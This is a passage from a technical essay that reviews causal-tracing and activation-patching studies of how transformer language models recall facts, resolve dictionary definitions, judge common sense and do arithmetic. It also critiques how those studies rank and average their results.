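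In GPT, the last subject token is the only subject token that can attend to the full name, which might be the whole reason for the early site. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks, don't have this restriction, because every token can attend to the whole prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* nevertheless describes both sites in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two ordinary models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

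Dream is weak evidence because its developers started from Qwen's weights, so it may have inherited the early site. LLaDA is stronger evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, but its early site is the faintest. Even among facts that LLaDA and LLaMA predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was only 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's. Of six further models in the same study, five peaked at the last subject token. The exception, a small diffusion model derived from GPT-2, peaked at the first. A model can therefore have an early site even if no subject token has access to the whole name before the others, though such earlier access probably helps to make the site sharp.

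The findings about MLPs have replicated less consistently. Fierro and colleagues traced facts in several languages and found an early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, even for English. At the late site, both MLPs and attention had strong effects in all three models.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models, using 100 facts for each. In most GPT and LLaMA models the early site belonged mainly to MLPs. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring attention outputs in the early layers had an unusually large effect. Choe and colleagues then ran a version of the freezing test on the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated:

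| Model | Main component at the early site when restored | Effect lost by freezing attention | Effect lost by freezing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLPs | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLPs | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

For the last two models, the tests point to different components. Choe and colleagues attribute this difference to the freezing test, arguing that information can take other routes when one attention layer is blocked. In a third experiment, they set the outputs of each component to zero at the last subject token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced this count in the Qwen-based models, so they concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention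 layers.

The lopsided result of the freezing test suggests that early attention may only gather the parts of the name, after which MLPs look up the subject's properties. Restoring attention would then help a lot, freezing it would do little, and setting it to zero would leave the MLPs with an incomplete name, even if the attention weights held no facts. But gathering can't be the whole explanation. Choe and colleagues repeated the restorations with single-token subjects, which leave nothing to gather, and early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT. Neither the number of attention heads nor the size of the MLPs accounts for this difference between families.

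When restoring an MLP layer recovers the answer, the effect may not be traceable to one part of that layer. In mixture-of-experts models, each such layer contains many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) damaged the subject and then restored these layers at the final token. In Qwen3-30B, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of that layer's average recovery. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they selected in the same way did worse than the other active expert, and only the pair the router had chosen stood out from other pairs. They caution that such effects do not identify where a model stores knowledge.

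### Why a name is easy to trace

These results are clear largely because of the prompts. The subject is short and marked in advance. Names also tend to recur in the same form across the training text, so a model is likely to learn a response to "Space Needle" as a unit. Once attention has moved information about "Space" to the last token of "Needle", one vector can represent the whole subject.

The rest of the prompt affects this step very little. When the subject comes first, its last token can't attend to "is in downtown", so the model must build its representation of the landmark without information about the question. Geva and colleagues traced the later steps by stopping the final token from attending to certain words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with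 the largest drop in later layers. So the final token receives the relation first, then uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject representation the model has already built. This order also held when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

When the subject was a single token, the effect grew at the token immediately after it, which belongs to the relation, in all four models that Choe and colleagues tested this way. They suggest that one position gives the model too little space to accumulate information about the subject, so some of the early site's work moves to the next position.

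When a model reads a definition such as "the boundary of a surface", it may not have combined the words into "edge" by the time it reaches the last one. That exact string is probably rare in its training data, and the individual words also have other uses.

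## Traces of dictionary definitions

Aljaafari and colleagues traced GPT-J on 818 definitions of this kind, which makes theirs the closest study of the problem. They found nearly all of the most influential hidden states in the closing template, "is often referred to as:", and hardly any in the definition itself. Much of this result comes from how they counted states, but some of their findings about MLPs and attention are more reliable.

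### Definitions, model and damage

The English data come from WordNet, a lexical database that gives each sense of a word a short definition. Aljaafari and colleagues kept 8,348 pairs in which the answer was a single token made only of letters and the definition had at most 25 words. They trained the model on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, about 1,670.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J before tracing it, making ten passes over the training pairs with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They had also compared several prompts, including direct questions and versions that stated the answer's part of speech, and found that simple wording without extra hints worked best. Because the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of definitions followed by the same closing words, it may do more of its computation at those words than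 the original GPT-J would.

They traced only test definitions that the model had answered correctly. They added the usual noise of three standard deviations to each definition, then restored hidden states one at a time, and MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers. They ranked the cells of each grid by effect and examined the top 10 and the top 50.

If each word is one token and the colon is another, "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:" has 11 tokens. Its grid has 11 × 28 = 308 cells, so the top 10 cells make up about 3% of the grid and the top 50 about 16%.

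### Labels for the parts of a definition

To compare definitions that use different words, Aljaafari and colleagues labelled each phrase by its role in defining the answer. Silva, Handschuh and Freitas derived these labels from WordNet definitions in *Categorization of Semantic Roles for Dictionary Definitions* (2016). The supertype names a broader class that the thing belongs to. A differentia quality is an essential property that sets the thing apart from the rest of that class, and a differentia event is an essential action, state or process that does the same.

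In "the boundary of a surface", the supertype is "boundary" and the differentia quality is "of a surface". This definition has no differentia event. Silva and colleagues illustrate one with the definition of a roadhog, "a driver who obstructs others", where the event is "who obstructs others". Less common labels cover purposes, places of origin and incidental facts. Aljaafari and colleagues gave the template words their own label.

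The table shows how often each label appears among the highest-ranked cells.

| Cells ranked | Template words | Differentia quality | Differentia event | Supertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, top 10 | 70% | 11% | not given | 8% |
| MLP, top 50 | 49% | 31% | 7% | 6% |
| Attention, top 10 | 98% | at most 2% | at most 2% | at most 2% |
| Attention, top 50 | 54% | 34% | 7% | not given |
| Hidden states, top 10 | 99% | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
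| Hidden states, top 50 | 51% | 32% | 7% | not given |

Judging by the top 50 states, about half of the important states lie in the definition. With only the top 10, the model would seem to handle definitions almost entirely at the template, with the MLPs as a partial exception. For hidden states, the definition accounts for about 1% of the top 10 but about 61% of those ranked 11 to 50.

The contrast between components also depends on the cut-off. In the top 10, words of the definition account for about 30% of MLP cells, 2% of attention cells and 1% of hidden states. In the top 50, the figures are nearly equal, at 51%, 46% and 49%. Neither cut-off is obviously better, and both ignore the size of the effects, so a cell that recovers almost the whole answer counts the same as one that recovers very little.

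### One token can fill the list

Aljaafari and colleagues don't raise the objections that follow, which rest on the model's architecture and on arithmetic with their published figures.

Restoring the final token's last hidden state always recovers the answer fully, as shown earlier. Once attention has brought the last necessary piece of information to that token, its later states usually keep it, so restoring any of them recovers most of the answer. If this happens by layer 18 (of layers 0 to 27), the final token has ten strong cells, which can fill the top 10 even though they all reflect the same arrival of information.

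The published figures fit this explanation closely. Aljaafari and colleagues also averaged the traces, and the top 10 hidden states all lay in the model's last ten layers (18 to 27), whether they used the mean or the median. The 99% share for template words may therefore mean little more than that the information had usually reached those words by these layers.

The top 50 has the opposite problem. The final token has one cell per layer, so it can fill at most 28 of the 50 places, or 56%. The template's shares of 49%, 54% and 51% are all just below that limit. Other template words could add to these shares, but if the final token is the only one that matters much, weaker cells from the definition fill the remaining places. So the top 50 is no better evidence that the definition's words account for half the effect.

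The distribution of attention cells over layers supports the same conclusion. Layers 16, 17 and 18 contribute 61% of the top 10 cells, but layers 12 to 18 contribute only about 25% of the top 50. Those seven layers are a quarter of the model, so they would have the same share if the layer made no difference. That share is expected if the top 50 contain nearly all of the final token's row.

For attention, Aljaafari and colleagues report that the last token appears in about 78% of the top 50. This figure can't be a share of states, because one token can fill at most 56% of the top 50, and they give only 54% for the whole template. The 78% may refer to a larger region at the end of the prompt.

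For MLPs and attention, the overlapping windows cause similar double counting. Most layers belong to ten neighbouring windows, so one influential layer at one token can produce ten high-ranking cells. Aljaafari and colleagues noticed that high MLP effects at a label often continue over several layers and took this as evidence that the model preserves important information from layer to layer. However, ten-layer windows would produce such runs even if only one layer mattered.

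### Longer phrases get more chances

A label that covers more tokens has more cells in the grid and so more chances to appear in a list. In the prompt about "edge", the template has 6 of the 11 tokens, so it would fill 55% of the places if the cells were drawn at random. If the definition had 12 tokens, the template would fill 33%. Aljaafari and colleagues describe no correction for this, so it is hard to say whether a share of about 50% is high or low.

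The same problem affects the comparison between roles. Suppose that a typical definition has three tokens of differentia quality for every token of supertype, as "of a surface" has compared with "boundary". Dividing the MLP shares by the number of tokens gives the following:

Top 10: supertype 8%, differentia quality 11% / 3 = 3.7%

Top 50: supertype 6.2%, differentia quality 31.4% / 3 = 10.5%

Per token, the supertype is about twice as prominent as the differentia quality in the top 10, but less prominent in the top 50. This comparison relies on an assumed three-to-one ratio, but it shows that the cut-off can reverse the order of the roles as well as change the template's share.

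Some roles are also rarer than others. Silva and colleagues analysed 100 randomly chosen noun and verb definitions and found a supertype in 99. Their counts of common patterns include a differentia quality in at least 46 definitions and a differentia event in at least 25. Part of the gap between 31% and 7% in the MLP top 50 may therefore come from how often dictionaries use each role and how many words they give it.

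The labels probably contain errors. In *Multi-Relational Hyperbolic Word Embeddings from Natural Language Definitions*, Valentino, Carvalho and Freitas (2023) trained language models to assign these roles to each token, using about 4,000 hand-labelled WordNet definitions. The version they adopted was correct about 86% of the time. Aljaafari and colleagues labelled more than twice that many definitions, so they presumably labelled at least some of them automatically.

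Some of the distinctions between roles are hard even for people. Silva and colleagues count "for drawing water" as a differentia event in the definition of a water faucet, because a faucet that can't do this isn't a water faucet. But in the definition of redundancy as repeating messages "to reduce the probability of errors", they count the quoted phrase as a purpose, because the repetition is still redundant if it doesn't reduce errors. Mistakes in labeling these roles make the comparison between them less reliable, but hardly affect the template's share, because the template's words are always the same.

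### What zero-padding does to an average

Prompts of different lengths produce grids with different numbers of rows. To average them, Aljaafari and colleagues selected inputs of similar length, about 80% of the data, and appended zeros to the shorter ones. A zero in a trace normally means that restoring a state had no effect, but here it can also mean that the prompt had no token in that row.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Take three prompts with 10, 11 and 12 tokens. In each of them, restoring the final token's state at a certain layer has an effect of 0.80, and restoring any other token's state at that layer has none. With the zeros at the end, the three final tokens fall in different rows:

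| Row | 10-token prompt | 11-token prompt | 12-token prompt | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 11 | no token, so 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 12 | no token, so 0 | no token, so 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0 |

The mean turns one strong effect into three weak ones, and the median removes it. Inserting the zeros between the definition and the template would keep the template words aligned. Choosing prompts of similar length only reduces the problem, because even a one-token difference moves every template word to another row.

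One published result looks suspicious for this reason. In the median trace of hidden states, 48% of the top 50 effects are in layers 15 to 27, 28% in layers 0 to 7 and 24% in layers 8 to 14. If the layer made no difference, the figures would be 46%, 29% and 25%. The list may contain whole rows of the grid, or there may have been fewer than 50 effects above zero, with ties filling the remaining places. Either way, the list gives almost no information about which layers matter. The same check isn't possible for the mean trace because its reported bands overlap.

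### Early MLPs and words close to the answer

These objections weaken the MLP finding least. When a definition contained a word close in meaning to the answer, restoring early MLP outputs at that word often had a large effect. For the answer "edge", the strongest effect was at "boundary". When the definition had no such word, the strongest effects were at the last tokens and in higher layers.

The architecture does not require an early effect at "boundary". The layer counts also support an early effect. Layers 0, 3 and 4 each contributed around 12% of the top 10 MLP cells, compared with 3.6% per layer under an even spread. In the median MLP trace, layers 0 to 7 held about half of the top 50 cells, while an even spread would give them 29%.

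This effect is in the middle of the damaged phrase, before "surface", whereas the early site for facts is at the end of the subject. The model therefore seems able to get useful information from one word of a definition before it has processed the rest.

As with named subjects, the traces don't show whether the early MLPs at "boundary" supply related meanings or only a clean version of the word. Aljaafari and colleagues take the concentration of effects in a few MLP states as evidence that MLPs retrieve stored concepts by key, but restoring the word's identity could produce the same concentration.

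They call the units of meaning that come directly from input words "basis concepts", and those that form later from combinations "emergent concepts". The two patterns in the traces could still come from a single mechanism. Restoring one word works only if that word alone makes the answer fairly likely, as "boundary" probably does for "edge", so the patterns could differ because some definitions contain such a word and others don't.

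One example from Aljaafari and colleagues uses a definition containing the number word "million". Restoring hidden states or attention outputs at that word had little effect, and all the important states were at the last token. They suggest that the model treats written-out numbers as concepts and makes little use of their numerical value. But the answer could depend heavily on "million" even if restoring that word alone doesn't recover it while the rest of the definition is noisy. A removal test on that word could distinguish these explanations.

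The attention results partly hold. Attention peaks at layers 16 to 18, about 60% of the way through GPT-J, roughly comparable to the peak Meng and colleagues found at layer 32 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. The architecture doesn't fix this depth, so much of the information GPT-J uses from the definition probably does reach the final token around these layers.

### Other wordings and another language

To check their results, Aljaafari and colleagues had ChatGPT write five rewordings of each test definition. The fine-tuned model answered about 42% of these correctly, and they traced only the correct ones. Those are probably the easier rewordings, or the ones closest to the original, so the comparison can't show what happens when a change of wording stops the model from identifying the concept.

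The location of the MLP effects changed with the wording of the definition. For one word, the effects appeared at "isolated" in one definition, at "solitary" in another and at "without company" in a third, and in each case they were strongest where the definition first expressed that meaning. This counts against the idea that a concept has one fixed MLP site in the trace, and it supports the view that early MLP effects depend on particular words. The attention patterns near the end of the prompt were much more stable.

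For Spanish, they used 7,815 definitions and BERTIN GPT-J-6B, a version of GPT-J trained further on Spanish text. They fine-tuned this model for the task too. When the Spanish WordNet had no entry for a word, they machine-translated the English definition. Attention and hidden states again had their strongest effects at the last token. The MLP effects, however, were more pronounced towards the end of the definition and covered a slightly wider range of layers.

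Because of the model's architecture, hidden states at the last token in the last layers will dominate a trace in any language. The agreement between English and Spanish on this pattern therefore only weakly supports Aljaafari and colleagues' interpretation that the model processes definitions in a way that doesn't depend on the language. The same applies to their finding that the patterns hardly change with the length of the definition or the answer's part of speech. These replications add most where the architecture doesn't determine the result, as with the MLPs.

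They acknowledge several limitations. They studied only a few models of similar size, and only sentence-level meaning with one-token answers. They mostly examined each component separately, without testing how the components affect one another, and they treated each layer's attention as a whole instead of separating its heads. Their choice of tracing may also have hidden other insights.

Another limitation is that the experiments only restored states and did not remove them. The paper describes the traces as showing "necessary and critical states", but no result in the table shows that the model needs a given state.

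### Is the last state a summary of the concept?

The final token may still be important. The model has to combine the words somewhere before it can name the concept, and studies that read information directly from its hidden states suggest that the end of the prompt holds something like a summary.

Xu and colleagues gave models examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the matching word, followed by a new description and an arrow. They treated the hidden state at the last arrow as a summary of the concept. To test this, they averaged the states for known members of each category, such as animals or tools, and assigned each remaining concept to the category with the nearest average.

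Across 15 models, using the state at the arrow put 88% to 92% of concepts in the right category, compared with 57% to 76% for the state just before it. FastText, a standard set of fixed word vectors, reached 78%. Something useful therefore happens at the arrow, even though the arrow itself has no meaning. The colon in the tracing prompt may have a similar function.

But most of the information was already present one token before the arrow. Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers to read individual features from the states, such as whether a thing lives under water. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a concept with the feature above one without it. The average AUC was 93% to 95% just before the arrow and 96% to 97% at the arrow. At the arrow, the model seems mainly to rearrange the information so that related concepts lie closer together, and to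 add only a little.

The state before the arrow is at the end of the description, much like the state at "surface" in the "edge" example. Such a state can contain a lot of information about the concept and still rank low in a trace, because the final token's late states take the top ranks. The comparison is only suggestive because Xu and colleagues used different models and prompts.

In Mistral-7B at least, the state at the arrow seems to reflect the answer the model is about to write as well as the meaning of the description. When Xu and colleagues paired the descriptions in the examples with the wrong words, categorisation in Mistral fell from 91.5% to 45.0%. In Pythia-6.9B, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.5%.

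*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* extends this work to larger models. LLaMA3-70B correctly named 79.5% of the described objects with one example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24. The researchers used the states at the arrow in the second-to-last layer to measure how similar each pair of concepts was, then compared the pattern of similarities with the one from 120 examples. The correlation rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, so the structure of the representation stabilized as the answers improved.

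The same study tested how much the result depends on wording and word order. Accuracy was 83.0% on new descriptions of the same objects and 77.5% when the researchers scrambled all the words of each original description. Since the model could name most of the objects without word order, a few telling words are probably enough to identify many concepts. Tracing may well show bright cells at single content words for these concepts, but it may not for concepts that depend on how the words fit together.

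### What can be read and what is stored

These results support the claim that information about a concept can be read at the end of the prompt, but they do not show that the model stores the concept there. The state at the colon exists only while the model processes that prompt. The weights that turned "boundary" and "surface" into "edge" remain afterward, and they may be spread over many layers and may have acted at any of the earlier positions.

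An experiment with misleading examples shows how much such a state depends on the prompt. The researchers working with LLaMA3-70B paired a description with a wrong label, then asked for the word that matched the same description. With no other examples, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often. The description stayed the same, so the model must have used the whole prompt to work out its answer rather than simply looking up the description.

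Information that can be read from a model's states does not have to affect what the model writes. The same researchers caution that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations" in ordinary text generation, and Xu and colleagues say that their work offers no mechanistic explanation of how models do the task. If restoring a state in a trace recovers the answer, that state can influence the output. But the final token's last state can influence the output whatever the prompt, so evidence that the model builds a summary would have to come from earlier layers, such as the layer where the final token's row starts to climb. Lists of top cells don't show where that happens.

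### From the name to the definition

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, traced concepts in the opposite direction. Their main example is the concept "publisher" in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. One type of prompt named a particular publisher and continued "is a type of". Another was "The definition of publisher is", and a third combined the two to ask whether a particular company is a type of publisher. They added noise to the names of the company and the concept, and averaged the results over all the companies.

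The prompts about companies showed much the same pattern as other facts, with MLPs dominant at the early site and attention at the late site. For the definition of "publisher", both MLPs and attention mattered at the early site. At the late site, attention was strongest in the middle layers and MLPs were strongest in the last few. The pattern for "school" was similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that general concepts may depend more on attention in the early layers than facts about individual companies do.

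Both patterns come from the same model, so a difference between model families can't explain them, but differences between the prompts might. The company's name comes first in its prompt, so attention at the name can draw only on the name itself. "Publisher" comes after "The definition of", so attention there can also draw on the words that request a definition. The evidence for the concept is also limited, since "The definition of publisher is" names no company and there is only one such prompt to trace. This experiment also avoids the difficulty of an answer that depends on many words, because the prompt contains a single short name and the answer is the definition.

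In the combined prompt, the last input token had the greatest influence, and the strongest attention effects moved to different layers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a larger role for early attention in linking companies to concepts. As printed, this prompt ends with the concept's name, so its final token is one of the damaged tokens, unlike in the other two prompts. Restoring a state there can therefore repair the concept's name as well as recover information from the rest of the prompt.

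## Experiments that change one part of the prompt at a time

Adding noise to a whole definition corrupts every content word at once, so the trace can't show which word's information a restored state carries. An experimenter can instead change only one role in the prompt, such as the subject, the verb or one defining feature. The two runs then differ only in that role, so restoring a state can affect the answer only if the state carries some of that difference.

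The experimenter can change the words in that role by adding noise to them or by replacing them with comparable words, which is called a token swap. After a swap, the second prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own answer.

### One prompt, several questions

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with prompts about the Colosseum. To complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", a model has to identify the landmark, the language and the requested attribute. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes the answer to "Paris", and patching between the two prompts finds states that carry the landmark's identity or the retrieved city. Translating the prompt into Italian keeps the landmark and the question the same, so patching finds where the model represents the language. Patching after changing "city" to "country" finds the states that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the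 model retrieves.

Two swaps that produce the same new answer can trace different information. In the John and Mary task, the original prompt names John and Mary and then repeats John, so the answer is Mary, the second name. If the experimenter repeats Mary instead, the answer becomes John, the first name, so both the name and its position have changed. If the experimenter also reverses the opening to "Mary and John", the answer is still John, but John now comes second. Only the name differs from the original answer, so patching misses states that encode just the position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploration, because they make restoring more sensitive, and wide changes for checking a finished hypothesis.

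A swap can also break the connection between words. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the answer is "C". One experiment traced the inference by replacing only the second "B" with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected. This exposed an attention head in layer 11 that reads the second "B" from the position of "C" and lowers the score of "B" as an answer. Another experiment on the same task traced the identity of the terms by replacing all the letters, which exposed heads that carry particular letters to the final token.

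### Noise on the subject, the verb or the object

Whether a statement such as "Soil absorbs oil" is plausible depends on its subject, verb and object together. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, asked GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL to label such statements true or false instead of completing them, because a prompt such as "People eat" has many good continuations. So does a prompt that asks for a definition. They then added noise to the subject, verb or object, one at a time, and ran a separate causal trace for each.

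Without fine-tuning, the task was too hard for the models. GPT-2 XL scored 51% to 52%, close to guessing, on PEP3k (statements about physical events) and 20Q (drawn from games of twenty questions), and its traces showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, it scored 77% on PEP3k and 74% on 20Q, and its traces showed strong effects in early layers at the noised words, along with the usual late-layer effect at the final token.

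Gupta and colleagues call the late effect trivial and the early one informative. But when the noised verb is a single token, its row must start with a strong effect, as it does for a one-token subject. The layers where the effects peak and tests that freeze the MLPs are more informative. Those tests showed that early MLPs contributed to the effect at the noised word, whatever its role.

Gupta and colleagues also corrected the models' mistakes by editing MLP weights at the last token of the subject, verb or object. They chose the settings on one set of statements and then tried them on new ones. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, where the F1 score combines precision and recall:

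| Role | Layer where the trace peaked | Layers of the best edit | F1 on the statements used for choosing | F1 on new statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 1–5 | 90.5% | 84.7% |
| Verb | 5 | 6–8 | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Object | 12 | 3–5 | 94.4% | 86.7% |
| No edit | – | – | 77.1% | 76.5% |

The later peak for the object makes sense if the model combines the words there, because only the object's position, of the three, has access to the whole statement. However, the best edit at the object was in layers well below that peak. On 20Q, the verb was the worst place to edit, with an F1 of 79.0% on new statements, compared with 86.5% for the subject and 88.1% for the object. Neither dataset supports a general rule about which role holds common-sense knowledge.

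Gupta and colleagues also found that an edit worked less well when the word at which they had made it was replaced. After editing at the subject, they replaced one word of each PEP3k statement with a synonym. GPT-2 XL gave the right label 57% of the time when the verb changed and 59% when the object changed, but only 28% when the subject changed. The unedited model scored 21% to 23% on these statements. An edit at the object failed in the same way when the object changed. The correction therefore seems tied to a particular word in a particular role more than to the idea the statement expresses.

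### The entity's side and the relation's side

Researchers can make the same comparison between roles with facts. Most traces corrupt the subject, one of the fact's two entities, and leave the relation intact. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, instead added noise to the relation words of 1,207 facts and traced GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They found early effects at the relation words and a strong effect of middle-layer attention at the last noised token. They concluded that relational knowledge depends on higher MLP layers and on attention in the middle and upper layers, whereas earlier work had located facts in lower MLPs.

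The two maps would probably differ even if the fact had a single location, because the restored state has to supply different information in each case. It has to supply which landmark the prompt is about when the subject is noisy, and which property of the landmark is being requested when the relation is noisy. The difference between the maps therefore doesn't show that the model stores entities and relations separately.

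Word order also complicates the comparison. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation runs to the end, so the last noised token is also the final token, where attention usually has a strong effect in any trace of a fact. Prompts that put the relation first would help separate the effect of the relation's role from the effect of its position.

Wei and colleagues base their second argument on editing. They reason that if a fact is one unit, changing it from either side should have the same result. They used several editing methods, including ROME, which Meng and colleagues had based on their traces. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits from the relation's side succeeded in 99.99% of tests from that side but only 27.9% of tests from the entity's side. Edits from the entity's side succeeded in 99.9% of tests from that side and 96.1% of tests from the relation's side.

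The asymmetry suggests that the two kinds of edit aren't interchangeable, but separate storage isn't the only possible explanation. Gupta and colleagues' synonym tests suggest that an edit can be tied to the words where the researcher makes it. A relation edit could then fail when tested through the entity, even if the model originally used the same weights for both.

### Arithmetic with a same-answer control

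Arithmetic questions resemble definitions more than single-subject facts do, because changing any operand or the operator usually changes the answer. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", mainly in GPT-J. They took two questions with the same operator and different operands, copied the output of one MLP or attention layer at one token from the first question into the second, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

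Let r be the answer to the first question and r′ the answer to the second. If P is a probability before the copying and P* the probability afterwards, their indirect effect is

½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

The first term measures how much the copied state raises the first answer, and the second measures how much it lowers the other answer. The effects were large in the first MLP layer at the operands, in attention at the final token in layers 11 to 18, and in MLPs at the final token around layer 20. Changing the operator while keeping the operands gave a similar pattern.

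The score at one operand can be high even when the first answer hasn't come back. Suppose the questions are 25 + 7 and 14 + 19. If a copied state carries only the 25, the model should compute 25 + 19 = 44, which answers neither question. The probability of 32 may not rise, but if the probability of 33 falls from 0.60 to 0.02, the second term alone gives an effect of 14.5. The measure is therefore good at detecting a single operand, whose effect restoration alone would miss in an AND case, but it doesn't distinguish recovering one answer from losing the other. Stolfo and colleagues also replaced both operands together, so their experiment doesn't trace the first and second numbers separately.

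The most useful control in these experiments changes the operands without changing the result. For example, one prompt contains 25 + 7 and the other 14 + 18, and both answers are 32. Copying a component's activations between these prompts should still have an effect if the component carries the operands, but almost none if it carries only the result.

To compare conditions, they summed log(indirect effect + 1) over all MLPs and tokens, then calculated the share from the final token's MLPs in the later half of the model. GPT-J gave these shares:

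| What the pair of prompts tests | Share from late MLPs at the final token |
|---|---|
| Different operands and different results | 40.2% |
| Different operators | 31.4% |
| Different operands and the same result | 4.4% |
| Retrieving one of two numbers from the prompt | 8.7% |
| Facts about different subjects | 4.2% |

Holding the result fixed barely changed the attention effects. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries the operands to the final token, where the late MLPs produce the result. Number retrieval also has a number as its answer, so the low share there means the late MLPs can't simply be writing numbers.

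The control changes what the formula measures. When r and r′ are the same, the two terms combine into (P* − P)² / (2 × P × P*), which makes small changes look much smaller. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.40 counts as 0.025, whereas if the results differed, the same fall in r′ alone would contribute 0.125. This might account for part of the drop from 40.2% to 4.4%. But Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis with differences in log probability, which don't have this problem, and reached the same conclusions. The drop also appeared in Pythia, LLaMA and a version of LLaMA trained on arithmetic.

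Later experiments tested how much the operands need to interact before they reach the final token. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and replaced each token's state after layer 14 with an average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The state at one number then contained nothing about the other two. They let the final token read from the other positions only in layers 15 and 16. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it had originally got right.

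In a removal test on the unmodified model, blocking the final token's attention to the other words in layer 15 alone greatly reduced accuracy on every arithmetic task. So the model has no other route that fully replaces these layers. In GPT-J, the transfer needed more layers (eight, from 9 to 16), and the stripped-down model kept only 64.7% of the correct answers on two-number addition.

The same restrictions in Llama-3-8B preserved all the correct answers to "The sum of A and B is", with numbers in place of the letters. But they preserved only 0.5% of the correct answers to a word problem about the total number of cookies John and Jane have. Ordinary wording alone therefore doesn't break the pattern, but working out what to do with the numbers may require passing information between words in earlier layers. A definition could require this too, since "of a surface" specifies the kind of boundary.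 Results from plain sums can't establish that information from each content word of a definition moves separately to the final token.

### Swapping related nouns

In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) used noun swaps to test whether a model handles narrow concepts, such as soda, in earlier layers than the broader concepts that contain them, such as beverage. Their dataset has 892 prompts about animals, food and trees, and they tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

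One prompt reads "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel" and its partner asks for the colour of a cherry. Almeida and colleagues copied the hidden state at "Bagel" after a given layer into the position of "cherry" after the same layer. They then measured how much the score of "brown" rose. For each noun they took the five layers with the largest rises and calculated a weighted average of the layer numbers:

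centre = Σ wᵢ × lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(Δᵢ) / Σ exp(Δⱼ)

Here lᵢ is a layer's number and Δᵢ is how much the score rose when they copied the state at that layer. They averaged the centres of the nouns in each concept and compared each broad concept with the narrower ones directly below it.

The narrower concept usually had the earlier centre. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category, this happened in about 61% to 78% of comparisons. Across all 18, the figure ranged from 22% for trees in Llama-2-7B to 89% for trees in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages reflect only which concept came first, so a difference of a tenth of a layer counts as much as a difference of ten layers.

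Almeida and colleagues describe the centre as the place where a concept is stored, but the architecture suggests that it also depends on when information about the noun reaches the final token. Copying the noun's embedding instead of a later state would turn the second prompt into a question about the colour of a bagel. Copying the state in the last layers can't change the answer, because information about "cherry" has already reached the final token. The first prompt also contains the word "Bagel", so its state includes the name, whereas in the reverse dictionary task the model has to produce the name.

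Copying the output of single attention heads gave inconsistent results. The share of narrower concepts that came first ranged from 0% to about 80%, depending on the model and category. Almeida and colleagues infer that concepts are spread across several heads. This is plausible, but patching one head at a time can't distinguish a concept that needs several heads together from one that none of those heads carries. Almeida and colleagues suggest patching several heads at once to find out.

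### Swapping one word of a definition

None of these experiments swaps single words in a dictionary definition and traces the result, but the design carries over easily. The experimenter would start with "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:" and make two other prompts with the same grammar and number of tokens:

| Definition | Change | Plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| the boundary of a surface | none | edge |
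| the middle of a surface | "boundary" only | center |
| the boundary of a country | "surface" only | border |

After checking that the model gives the expected answers, the experimenter would store the states from the first prompt and copy them one at a time into the runs on each of the other prompts. Copying states from the other prompts into the first would test the effect of removing the first prompt's states.

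Changing one part of the definition at a time would separate two steps that appear as one in a trace of the fully damaged definition. In the earlier example, layer 12 brings in "boundary" and layer 20 brings in "surface", so the final token's row stays low until layer 20 when the whole definition is damaged. If only "boundary" is changed, the row can rise at layer 12 because "surface" is intact, while if only "surface" is changed, it rises at layer 20.

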